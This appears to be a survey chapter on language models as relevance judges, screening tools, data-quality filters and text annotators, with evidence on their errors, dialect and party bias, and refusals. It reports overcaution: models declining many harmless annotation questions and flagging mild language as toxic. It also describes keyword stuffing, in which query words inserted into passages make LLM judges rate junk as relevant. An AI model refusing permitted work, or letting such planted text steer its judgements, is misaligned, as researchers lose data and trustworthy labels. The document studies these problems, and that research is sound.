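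With the real answer added, most models gave ratings of 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues consider these ratings too low, but they seem about right for an otherwise irrelevant passage with one useful sentence. The sentence about grouped words should not have changed the ratings. Most of Qwen's stayed at 0, but Gemma's rose about as much as they did with the real answer. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma rated most of the irrelevant passages "perfectly relevant". Mistral and Qwen did this much less often.

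All four models also gave lower ratings to passages that had been shortened without changing their meaning. Lengthening passages raised low ratings but sometimes reduced high ones. If one group in a study writes shorter posts than another, filtering by these ratings could remove more of that group's relevant posts.

Larger models from 2023 and 2024 had similar problems with query words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 4,222 passages, 33% of which human assessors had called relevant. With a short prompt, GPT-4 called 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" labels but only 56% of its "relevant" ones.

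Alaofi and colleagues also inserted the query into passages of 100 random words, a trick known as keyword stuffing. With the short prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made far fewer errors of this kind, especially on nonsense. Every model made more errors on real but irrelevant passages with the query inserted, although GPT-4 usually rated these only 1. Ratings from the short prompt had agreed well with the assessors' ratings overall, so a researcher who checked only overall agreement would have missed the problem.

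The wording of the prompt changed the balance of errors. When Alaofi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain each rating before giving it, the share of passages it called relevant fell from 53% to 31%. Assessors agreed with more of its acceptances than before (68%) but fewer of its rejections (82%). Asking for explanations is therefore reasonable when building a clean sample, but a poor choice when every relevant text is needed.

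Matching words are a particular problem in an archive collected by keyword search, because every text in it contains at least one search term. The search has already removed the irrelevant texts that would have been easiest for the model to reject.

Newer models also overrate relevance, at least on one specialised collection. For *NORMASTCU* (2026), Fernandes, Castro and colleagues had four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judge whether legal norms in Portuguese were irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to 46 search queries. Each auditor rated between 57% and 67% of the query-norm pairs irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated about half irrelevant, and GPT-5 mini only about a quarter. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and the auditors strongly disagreed on 18% of pairs. But they all rated the norm irrelevant in 360 pairs, and GPT-5 mini rated nearly half of these higher.

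Sabiazinho-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese, also overrated relevance more than DeepSeek did, so training in the language did not prevent the error. The test had no English version, so it does not show whether using Portuguese made the error worse.

### Why bad ratings can produce good rankings

The best results for model ratings come from comparing search systems. Researchers run the same queries on each system, rate the texts it returns, and average the scores. They then check whether model ratings put the systems in the same order as human ratings, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

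τ = 1 − 2d,

where d is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, discuss a 2024 TREC comparison of 75 systems. The ranking based on ratings from UMBRELA, an open-source program that prompts a language model, had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on human ratings, so the two disagreed on only about 5% of pairs of systems. In the Brazilian study, Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems by how high the first relevant text appeared in the results. GPT-5 mini's tau was 0.94, even though it had overrated many norms. DeepSeek overrated less, but its tau was only 0.83 to 0.85.

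People do not always do better than the models. On another measure, which rewards systems for putting the most relevant texts first, the models' tau was between 0.81 and 0.92. Two of the four auditors scored only 0.54 against the auditors' combined ratings, although both had left more than 80 of the 812 pairs unrated. When the measure was the share of relevant texts in the top ten, the models' tau fell to between 0.79 and 0.87.

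A good ranking can survive many wrong ratings because equal error rates shrink the gap between two search systems without reversing it, just as they do with two groups of people. Suppose a model accepts 95% of relevant texts and 40% of irrelevant ones. If 60% of system A's results and 40% of system B's are relevant, the model will report 73% for A and 62% for B. Both figures are too high, but A still wins. With the same error rates for both systems,

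measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11. If a researcher uses the same model to filter 10,000 texts, of which 500 are relevant, it will keep 475 relevant texts and 3,800 irrelevant ones, so nearly nine tenths of the dataset will be off topic. A high tau is therefore good evidence that a model can compare search systems, but weak evidence that it can decide which texts belong in a dataset.

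Even for comparisons, small differences are hard to detect. Among the best 20 systems at TREC 2024, tau fell to 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Some of this difference may be chance, since people had rated the results of only 27 queries.

### Models judging results chosen by models

Comparisons also fail if the error rates differ between systems, which can happen when some of the systems use language models. Clarke and Dietz argue that rating a text's relevance and ranking it in search results are the same task. If a model does both, the evaluation mainly measures whether its ratings match its own rankings.

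A team including Clarke demonstrated this at TREC 2024. They pooled the top results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and submitted the resulting order as their entry. It placed fifth of 75 entries under model ratings and 28th under human ratings.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its results. Most systems improved by human ratings, so UMBRELA was useful as a search tool. But when UMBRELA also graded the results, its tau with human ratings fell to 0.63, and among the top five systems it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ratings.

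Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that the favouritism extends to other models' rankings. They compared language models' rankings of search results with an ideal ranking made from human ratings. Scored against the human ratings, the ideal ranking got 0.89 on the 2019 collection and the best model's ranking got 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ranking got 0.86 and the model's got 0.95. The human scoring is somewhat circular too, because a ranking made from human ratings must score well on those same ratings. Still, the reversal shows that the models' judgements of relevance matched each other more closely than they matched the assessors'.

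Balog and colleagues found no general preference among models for text written by models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low ratings than the originals. The test covered only one pair of models, but they came from the same family, where one might expect any preference to be strongest. This is mildly reassuring for anyone collecting recent online posts, many of which people now write with a model's help.

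Dataset building can also become circular if the same model selects the texts and then confirms that they are relevant. Its agreement with itself is little evidence of whether a person would have selected them. Using a different model for the check only partly solves this, since the two may make the same mistakes.

### Screening for systematic reviews

Systematic reviews offer the most direct test of models as filters. After searching databases, reviewers read thousands of titles and abstracts and discard the studies that do not meet written criteria. Recall matters most at this stage, as it does in the search.

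*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for current models. The team tested eleven models on three topics in materials science, with experts labelling 200 to 440 papers per topic. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores imply that it found about 94% of the relevant papers on machine learning for concrete, 98% of those on transport through tiny pores, and 88% of those on lithium extraction. On every topic, at least 94% of the papers it accepted were relevant. The lithium figure is rough, because the model found only 15 relevant papers in the collection of 2,533. Screening 10,000 papers would take under four minutes and cost about $41, whereas a person would need about 83 hours.

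Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, got much worse results with models nearly as recent. They tested eight new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on papers from 24 software engineering reviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reviewers and 0 is no better than guessing, the new models averaged 0.365, barely above the 0.347 of seven older ones. Scores depended more on the review than on the model.

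The human labels probably explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' experts applied the same written criteria that the models received. Huotala and colleagues took their labels from published reviews, and some of the reviews' criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract alone. A model that sees only the title and abstract can't reproduce decisions based on those criteria.

Other recent tests show how much recall varies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) covers five reviews of clinical trials, studies that imitate trials, and economic evaluations. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam and colleagues, 2026) tests 515 prompts on four medical reviews. Huotala and colleagues also summarise tests by Shameem and colleagues (2026) and Behrouzian and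 colleagues (2026).

| Model | Material | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three topics in materials science | 0.88 to 0.98 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane medical reviews | 0.32 to 0.72 | Behrouzian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Four software engineering reviews | 0.50 to 1.00 | Shameem and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Five medical and economic reviews | 0.90 to 1.00 | *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection* |
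| Qwen 2.5 | The same five reviews | 0.77 to 0.89 | *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection* |
| Llama and Mistral models | Four medical reviews | 0.84 on average | Adam and colleagues |

High recall often came with low precision. The average precision in Adam and colleagues' tests was only 18.5%, so more than four of every five papers the models kept were irrelevant. Qwen 2.5, by contrast, saved reviewers the most work of the three models tested on the five reviews, but it also missed more relevant studies than the other two.

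GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on concrete and lithium were also mostly misses, the reverse of overrating. One likely reason is that the prompt instructed the model to accept a paper only if it met every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. If a model judges each of six criteria correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept only 83% of the papers that meet all six. A long list of requirements therefore gives a model more chances to reject a good paper than a general question about relevance, which can lead it to judge generously. The effect may be smaller than this calculation suggests. When Huotala and colleagues derived each decision from separate judgments on the criteria, the results were only slightly worse than when they asked for an overall decision.

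People also miss studies, and their misses can follow a pattern. Li and colleagues revisited a hand-built dataset on the density of glass, whose makers had concentrated on certain journals and disciplines. Among one publisher's papers, the hand-built dataset included 48 from seven research fields, while GPT-5.6 Sol identified 205 from 38 fields. The model itself judged that those 205 contained the right data, so some may be mistakes, but it seems to have found useful work in fields where the original researchers had not looked.

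A model's misses can cluster as well, for example in studies from one region or in abstracts that describe an unfamiliar method. A second model may not catch them, since the models in Huotala and colleagues' tests mostly made the same decisions. Overall recall can also be high despite this pattern. If a review should include 80 studies in English and 20 in other languages, a model that finds 79 of the first group and 16 of the second has a recall of 0.95 but misses a fifth of the studies in other languages.

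## Quality filters and refusals: which texts drop out

A text can be on topic and still be useless because it is spam, a menu or a page of garbled characters. Researchers who collect text from the web therefore filter it for quality as well as relevance. Developers preparing training data for language models use the largest such filters, but these matter to other researchers too, because many public text collections have already passed through one. A social scientist can also afford to use this kind of filter on an archive of posts.

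### Copying one model's judgement

Running a large model on every page on the web would cost too much, so developers use it to label a sample and train a small program to imitate its labels. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) describes one such filter for FineWeb, a public collection of web text that had already been cleaned with simple rules. GPT-4o mini processed 20,000 documents line by line, either marking a line as clean or creating a label for its problem, which produced 547 different labels. After some pruning, another model sorted the labels into eight kinds of low-quality text, such as advertising and legal notices. A small classifier trained to predict these categories then scored every line in about 15 million documents. Removing the lines that scored below 0.5 cut the collection by 8%, and a stricter threshold of 0.9 cut it by 25%.

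GPT-4o mini labelled only about one document in 750, and a small classifier trained on those labels filtered the rest. Training averages out many of the random mistakes in the labels, but the classifier learns a consistent preference as a pattern. It also adds errors of its own. In a test on new lines, it chose the same category as GPT-4o mini 81% of the time and rejected 9% of the lines that GPT-4o mini had labelled clean. One reason may be that the classifier saw each line alone, while GPT-4o mini had seen up to 15 consecutive lines.

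GPT-4o mini tended to mark mild language such as "shut up" as toxic, which Henriksson and colleagues attribute to its safety features. Before training the classifier, they changed every label that occurred only once to "clean". They then read a sample of lines for each remaining label and changed the label to "clean" if most of the lines were fine. This restored 8,924 lines, about one in six of those the model had flagged. But they corrected whole labels, so a harmless line stayed out if its label was mostly right. A filter that marks mild language as toxic would remove some of the evidence from a study of online rudeness.

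Two people then checked 726 lines. Their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean was 0.78 and 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could see the labels they were correcting, which probably raised their agreement.

### What older classifiers learn

Many older filters use no ratings from a language model. The developer picks a reference set of text that is supposed to be good, such as Wikipedia, and trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what such a classifier rewards. If it works perfectly, the score of a text x is

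s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the text in the reference set and p_web(x) is its probability in the web collection. A text that is equally probable in both scores 0.5, and one that is ten times as probable in the reference set scores 0.91. A high score therefore requires a text to be unusual for the web as well as typical of the reference set. Plain, common writing can fail even if the reference set contains plenty of it.

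The classifier can treat any difference between the reference set and the web collection as a sign of quality, even an irrelevant one. The texts in one reference set, OpenOrca, were shorter than those in the web collection, and the classifier learned to prefer short texts. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca texts did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also trained the classifier on shorter web texts. A preference for a certain tone or subject would be harder to spot than one for length, which is easy to measure.

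### Filters and African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested both kinds of filter on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. They tested 16 filters:

| Type | Filters | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
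| Language detector | 1 | Whether the text is in English |
| Toxicity classifier | 1 | Whether the text resembles comments labelled as toxic |
| Reference-set filters | 8 | Whether the text resembles Wikipedia, books or other chosen sources |
| Filters based on language models | 6 | A large model's rating, or a small classifier's imitation of it |

They ran the 16 filters on web texts that an automatic classifier had identified, with a probability of at least 80%, as either African American Language (AAL) or the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the AAL texts lower average scores and so were more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were older classifiers that used Wikipedia as a reference. Replacing a reference set with a language model's judgement did not solve the problem, since at least five of the six filters based on language models disfavoured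 AAL, compared with seven or eight of the ten others.

This result is less certain for real AAL, because the automatic classifier often mislabeled texts as AAL. When three AAL speakers checked its choices in another web collection, C4, they found features of AAL in only 31% of the texts it had rated 80% to 90% likely to be AAL, and in 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. The supposed AAL texts were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, and a filter might react to length instead of dialect.

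Deas and colleagues also compared AAL in conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test did not include mainstream English, so it shows only which kinds of AAL are most likely to pass the filters. Transcripts of everyday speech are rare on the web, so their high scores do little to keep AAL in a web collection.

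The finished collections differ much more. The automatic classifier identified about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as AAL, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu contains only the pages that a small classifier, trained on Llama 3's ratings, scored as educational. Some drop was to be expected because such a filter removes most casual writing in any dialect, but a thirtyfold drop makes the collection almost useless for studying how Americans write.

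Simple rules can have similar effects. C4's developers removed pages that contained words from a block list. Deas and colleagues' counts imply that this removed 37% of the documents identified as African American Language (AAL), compared with about 8% of all documents. It also changed the mix of grammatical features in the remaining AAL. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature before filtering but much less common afterwards. A linguist using C4 would therefore underestimate how much people use the dialect and get a distorted picture of its grammar.

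### Regions and languages

Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that quality filters favoured text from wealthier, more educated areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as an example of how developers' values can enter the tools they build.

Developers now extend English filters to other languages, which could spread such preferences much further. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate about five million documents from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with two existing English filters, then trained a small network to predict these scores from the original texts. One of the English filters was the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was itself trained to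 imitate Llama 3's judgements, so the new filter imitates them indirectly.

Sabolčec and colleagues looked for regional and cultural bias by training language models on the filtered text and testing what the models knew about different countries. On a test of cultural knowledge, the larger models averaged 61.6%, compared with 61.4% after filtering with a classifier trained on examples in many languages. The average was 59.3% when the network had learned from English texts alone. The researchers conclude that adapting a filter in this way does not in itself add such bias if the English classifier and the embedding model are unbiased.

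That is a big condition, given how the English filters treated AAL. The test was also indirect, because it compared models trained on the output of different filters. It could not detect losses common to all the filters, and nobody checked which texts had dropped out. The result is reassuring about the translation step, but it does not show that the filtered text represents each country fairly.

The threshold also affects which texts drop out. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents in each language, which preserved the balance between languages. Their classifier still separated good text from bad in languages missing from its training data, but it gave text in those languages lower scores overall. A researcher who applied a single score threshold to a multilingual archive would therefore lose more text in those languages, even if it were just as good.

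### What better-trained models show

Developers defend quality filters by arguing that they improve the models trained on the data, and the evidence for this is strong. Henriksson and colleagues trained small models on the original and filtered versions of their collection. The models trained on filtered text matched the best sentence-completion score of those trained on the original in about a third less training time. Sabolčec and colleagues kept only the top 10% of documents, which raised their smallest models' average score from 38.5% to about 41%.

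These gains show that the discarded text was less useful for passing the tests, but they provide little evidence about whether the remaining text is representative. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests consist of things like exam questions and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAL. A filter could therefore remove every AAL text from a collection without lowering the scores.

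Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering can raise a model's test scores while making the selected text less like the reference texts meant to define quality. With two of their reference sets, stricter filtering produced models that answered more science questions correctly. But models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

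They conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding the best. This helps researchers, because removing menus and spam makes a research dataset only slightly less representative. In Henriksson and colleagues' tests, removing 8% of the text worked almost as well as removing 25%. Keeping only the top tenth may suit model training, but it is hard to justify in a study of how people write.

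### How often models fail to answer

Texts also drop out when a model refuses to judge them. If a filter returns only the items to keep, a refused item looks the same as a rejected one. If the model has to return a label for every text, refusals at least show up as missing labels.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, reports answer rates for 19 models in an audit of whether names and dialect affect labels. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the writer was lazy or a drug user. Törnberg treated a response as missing if the model refused, hedged or used a format that the script could not read. The models answered about 98% of the questions in the names experiment and 95% in the dialect experiment, but a few did much worse:

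| Model | Answered, names | Answered, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| The other 12 models | 98.5% to 100% | 98.9% to 100% |

A model that answered most questions on one task did not necessarily do so on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 left nearly a third of the questions about names unanswered but answered every question about dialect, while the Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

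The cause of the gaps is unclear. Törnberg attributes the low answer rates in the names experiment to safety filters in one place and to formatting errors in another. The difference matters because formatting errors may affect texts more or less at random, while safety filters react to content. An overall answer rate is not enough to identify the cause. The dialect experiment had 16 questions, so a rate of 80% could mean that a model skipped a fifth of the texts on every question, or that it gave no answers to three questions and answered almost everything else. Researchers should therefore report answer rates for each question and each group they compare.

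*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers from leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, and found that researchers often did not report how they had handled refusals. One team, which asked GPT whether posts were offensive, among other things, discarded data that had triggered a content filter. Another repeated its request until the model returned a number. Refusals may sometimes be harmless. In one paper, the refused texts seemed to contain too little information to score, and in another, removing the refusals did not affect the overall results. Desai and colleagues warn that these findings may not hold elsewhere.

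### Dropping, repeating or relabelling

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hostile. A model labels every post it answers correctly, but it answers for only 70% of the hostile posts and 98% of the others. If the researcher drops the refusals, 140 hostile posts and 784 others remain, and the measured share of hostile posts is 15.2% instead of 20%. In general,

measured share = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀),

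where p is the true share, a₁ is the answer rate for hostile posts and a₀ is the rate for the others. The result is correct only if the two rates are equal. A script that records refusals as "not hostile" does even worse, giving 14%.

As with an uneven keyword search, a comparison between two parties is still valid if, within each party, the model is no more likely to refuse hostile posts than other posts. Weighting can then correct the overall average. The comparison is distorted when refusals depend on hostility, especially if they do so more strongly for one party.

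In the example, 76 of the 1,000 posts have no label. The true share of hostile posts would be 14% if none of the unlabeled posts were hostile and 21.6% if all of them were. A study can safely report a conclusion that holds across this range. With Claude Haiku 4.5's answer rate on names, the range would be about 30 points wide, which is too wide for most purposes.

Asking again works well for formatting errors and other failures that occur by chance. If the model has an independent 70% chance of answering each time, three attempts will produce an answer for 97% of the posts. More attempts will not help if a safety filter blocks the same 30% every time. When refusals depend partly on chance and partly on content, the posts that eventually get through may be the milder ones, with the most hostile still missing. A number obtained by asking repeatedly may also be a guess.

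Rewording the prompt or switching to another model often gets an answer, but the refused texts are then labeled under a different configuration from the rest. If the second model is more likely to label a post hostile, the group whose posts were refused more often will appear more hostile. It is better to use the new configuration for every text, or at least to run it on a sample of the answered texts and compare the labels.

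People can label the texts that a model refuses. This takes little work if refusals are rare, although reading the most abusive posts is unpleasant. But combining human and model labels can create a false difference between groups. Suppose two groups write equally hostile posts, and people would label 20% of any batch hostile but the model only 10%. If the model refuses 5% of group A's posts and 30% of group B's, and people label those, the measured shares of hostile posts will be 10.5% for A and 13% for B. Researchers can detect this by having the same people label a random sample of the posts the model answered, without knowing which posts it refused.

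## Labels that shift with cues about the author or source

A codebook normally defines labels by a text's content, so a threat should get the same label whoever makes it. But a model's label can change with cues about the writer even when the content stays the same. The prompt may include the writer's name, party or nationality, and the writing itself may reveal a dialect. Researchers measure the effect by giving a model versions of the same text that differ in one cue, then comparing its labels across many texts.

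One way to picture the effect is to treat the cue as extra evidence:

odds of the label, given text and cue = odds given the text alone × weight of the cue.

The weight a model gives a cue depends on how often the cue and the label occur together in its training text. Suppose a party's name triples the odds that a statement opposes immigration. If the label "negative" has a 50% chance based on the statement alone, adding the name raises it to 75%. If the chance is already 98%, the name raises it only to just over 99%. Models do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it explains why cues tend to matter most when a text is ambiguous. In a study that compares the parties, the result is differential error, meaning that the labeling errors differ by party.

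### Small effects of names, large effects of dialect

Törnberg's audit of 19 models, mentioned in the previous section, collected more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements. In the first experiment, he inserted first names into 211 short introductions such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." He compared pairs of texts that differed only in the name, with one name typical of white Americans and the other of Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic people. The models answered 39 questions about each person, such as whether they were more likely than not to be aggressive, intelligent or hireable.

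Most of the gaps were a few percentage points or less. On average, the models called people with Black names aggressive 1.2 points more often than people with white names. They called people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often but confident 3.6 points less often. They called people with Hispanic names poor 2.2 points more often. They rated all four groups less self-disciplined, by 2.6 points for Arab names and up to 6.0 for Black names. Contrary to the stereotype, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names less angry.

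The gaps were statistically significant in only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group after correcting for the number of tests. Their direction was much more consistent than their size. For example, 18 models rated Black names as more aggressive and 18 rated Asian names as less confident, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But every model saw the same names, so a quirk in the list would affect them all. The Arab men's names include Alain and Rajesh. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest old age as much as race.

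The introductions said almost nothing about the traits in question, so the names probably had more influence than they would in a text full of evidence. Even so, a gap of 1.2 points matters if the label is rare. If 2% of each group's texts are truly aggressive, that gap would make aggressive texts look 60% more common in one group than in the other.

The second experiment used dialect as the cue. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages of complaint or confrontation in standard American English, then rewrote them in AAL by applying nine of its grammatical features. He and several of the other researchers below call the dialect African American Vernacular English. The models answered 14 of the questions from the first experiment about the introductions, and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry. The table compares the two experiments on questions they shared, in percentage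 points averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAL instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

Every model rated the AAL introductions as less professional than the standard ones, but the gap ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points. Llama 4 Maverick, an extreme case, called 94% of the standard introductions professional and none of the AAL ones. It also linked 22% of the AAL introductions to prison, but none of the standard ones.

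### Why hireability went both ways

Every model rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and also favoured Black names over white ones. In experiments, human employers usually do the opposite and call back fewer applicants with minority names. When the cue was dialect, all 19 models favoured the standard version.

Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for name-based discrimination during post-training, because such discrimination in hiring is well known and easy to test for, while paying less attention to dialect. The explanation is plausible, but he did not compare models before and after post-training. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback, a form of post-training, made models' statements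 about Black people more favourable when race was explicit, but left their associations with the dialect as negative as before.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that stating which dialect a tweet was in often made the gaps between dialects larger, at least when the model saw both versions together. This is evidence against the idea that developers have corrected bias from visible cues but not from hidden ones. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tested a model only on hiring decisions, with names as the cue, would conclude that it favours minorities and would learn nothing about how it labels their writing.

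### Which dialect gaps are errors

The two largest gaps in the table are also the hardest to interpret, because many people would call standard English more professional and some codebooks define a professional tone partly by grammar. A model that rates the AAL version lower may be applying the word as most human coders would. Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis, because AAL follows its own rules as strictly as standard English does. That is true of the grammar, but "professional" describes a social convention, which may itself be unfair. A label that reflects this convention might suit a study of how employers see applicants, but it would not suit a study of how courteous or competent the applicants are.

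"Educated speaker" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to a person's schooling or to a manner of speaking. On the more factual question of whether the person had attended university, the gap was only 6.1 points, compared with 68.8 for "educated speaker". The models seem to have treated "educated speaker" mainly as a label for style, so a clearer definition might remove much of the 68.8-point gap.

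The results for toxicity and anger are smaller but more worrying. Each pair of messages made the same complaint, and few codebooks would count grammar as evidence of anger. Yet all 19 models rated the AAL messages as angry more often, by 15.3 points on average, and 18 rated them as toxic more often, by 9.1 points. Studies of online hostility depend on such labels. If two groups sent the same messages in different dialects, a study using these models would report that one group was angrier.

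Some of the gap could come from the rewriting. One of the nine features was "real" as an intensifier, as in "real tired", and a double negative can sound emphatic. Applying the features by rule may also produce denser dialect than people write. There were only 20 pairs of messages, and the anger gap was statistically significant in 9 of the 19 models.

Kondapally and colleagues avoided the artificial dialect by starting from 2,019 real tweets in AAL, which crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They again rated the AAL versions as ruder and more aggressive, although most effects were small to moderate when the model rated one tweet at a time. This design has the opposite weakness, since crowd workers may tone down a tweet when they rewrite it. Both designs found effects in the same direction, which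 is fairly good evidence that dialect itself affects the ratings.

The gaps grew when the two versions of a tweet appeared side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Törnberg had presented his texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. Batching saves money, but it can lead the model to contrast the texts, so his gaps may be larger than a researcher would get by sending each text separately.

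The problem extends beyond the United States. Abdullah and Orji compared standard American English with AAL, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, using 260 sentences in all four varieties. They measured the probability that ten downloadable models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "risky" after each sentence, in prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated AAL and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English are both Nigerian, but the latter has more prestige, so the models seem to respond to prestige as well as identity. These shifts in probability may be too small to change a label. A language model also wrote the Nigerian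 versions of the sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

### Party labels

Political texts allow an unusually direct comparison between models and people. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people code 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration and multiculturalism. Each statement either had no party label or was randomly attributed to one of four parties, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The coders rated statements as more positive when they were attributed to the Greens and more negative when they were attributed to the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the two centrist parties had no clear effect.

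Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled all five versions of every statement ten times. The table shows, in percentage points, how a party label changed the share of statements that the models called positive or negative. The People's Party figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

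| Party label | Models: "positive" | Models: "negative" | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 | More positive |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 | No clear effect |
| People's Party (centre-right) | about −2 | about +2 | No clear effect |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 | More negative |

The labels for the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Freedom Party affected all four models. The People's Party label had a negative effect in every model except GPT-3.5, but its overall effect was statistically significant only after accounting for differences between statements. If the Greens and the Freedom Party had published the same 200 statements, a study using these models would have reported a share of positive statements about 30 points higher for the Greens.

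Whether the models were more biased than the human coders depends on the calculation. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), reports that the Green label raised the chance of a positive rating by 22 percentage points for human coders and 45.6 for models. The 45.6 is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because it applies to a statement of average tone, which the models would usually call neutral, while the 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including many that were already clearly positive or negative. For a statement of average tone, the estimates imply that the Green label raises the models' chance of answering "positive" from about 14% to 60%. Comparing 22 with 45.6 is fairer than comparing 22 with 13.9, because both figures come from the same kind of statistical model, and it suggests that the cue had about twice as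 much effect on the models.

When shown the Social Democrats' name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed theirs in both directions about equally often, which looks like random error rather than a reaction to the party.

When told to ignore the party, the models rated statements labelled as Green or Social Democratic even more positively than before. But the effect depended on the subject. In a second set of 200 statements, mostly on less divisive issues, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between the parties' labels. The parties' positions on immigration are well known in Austria, and the models seem to have learned them too.

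*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped the names of politicians in news sentences, with invented names as controls. According to a summary in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), the invented names changed the sentiment label less than the real ones did. The models therefore drew on what they had learned about real politicians.

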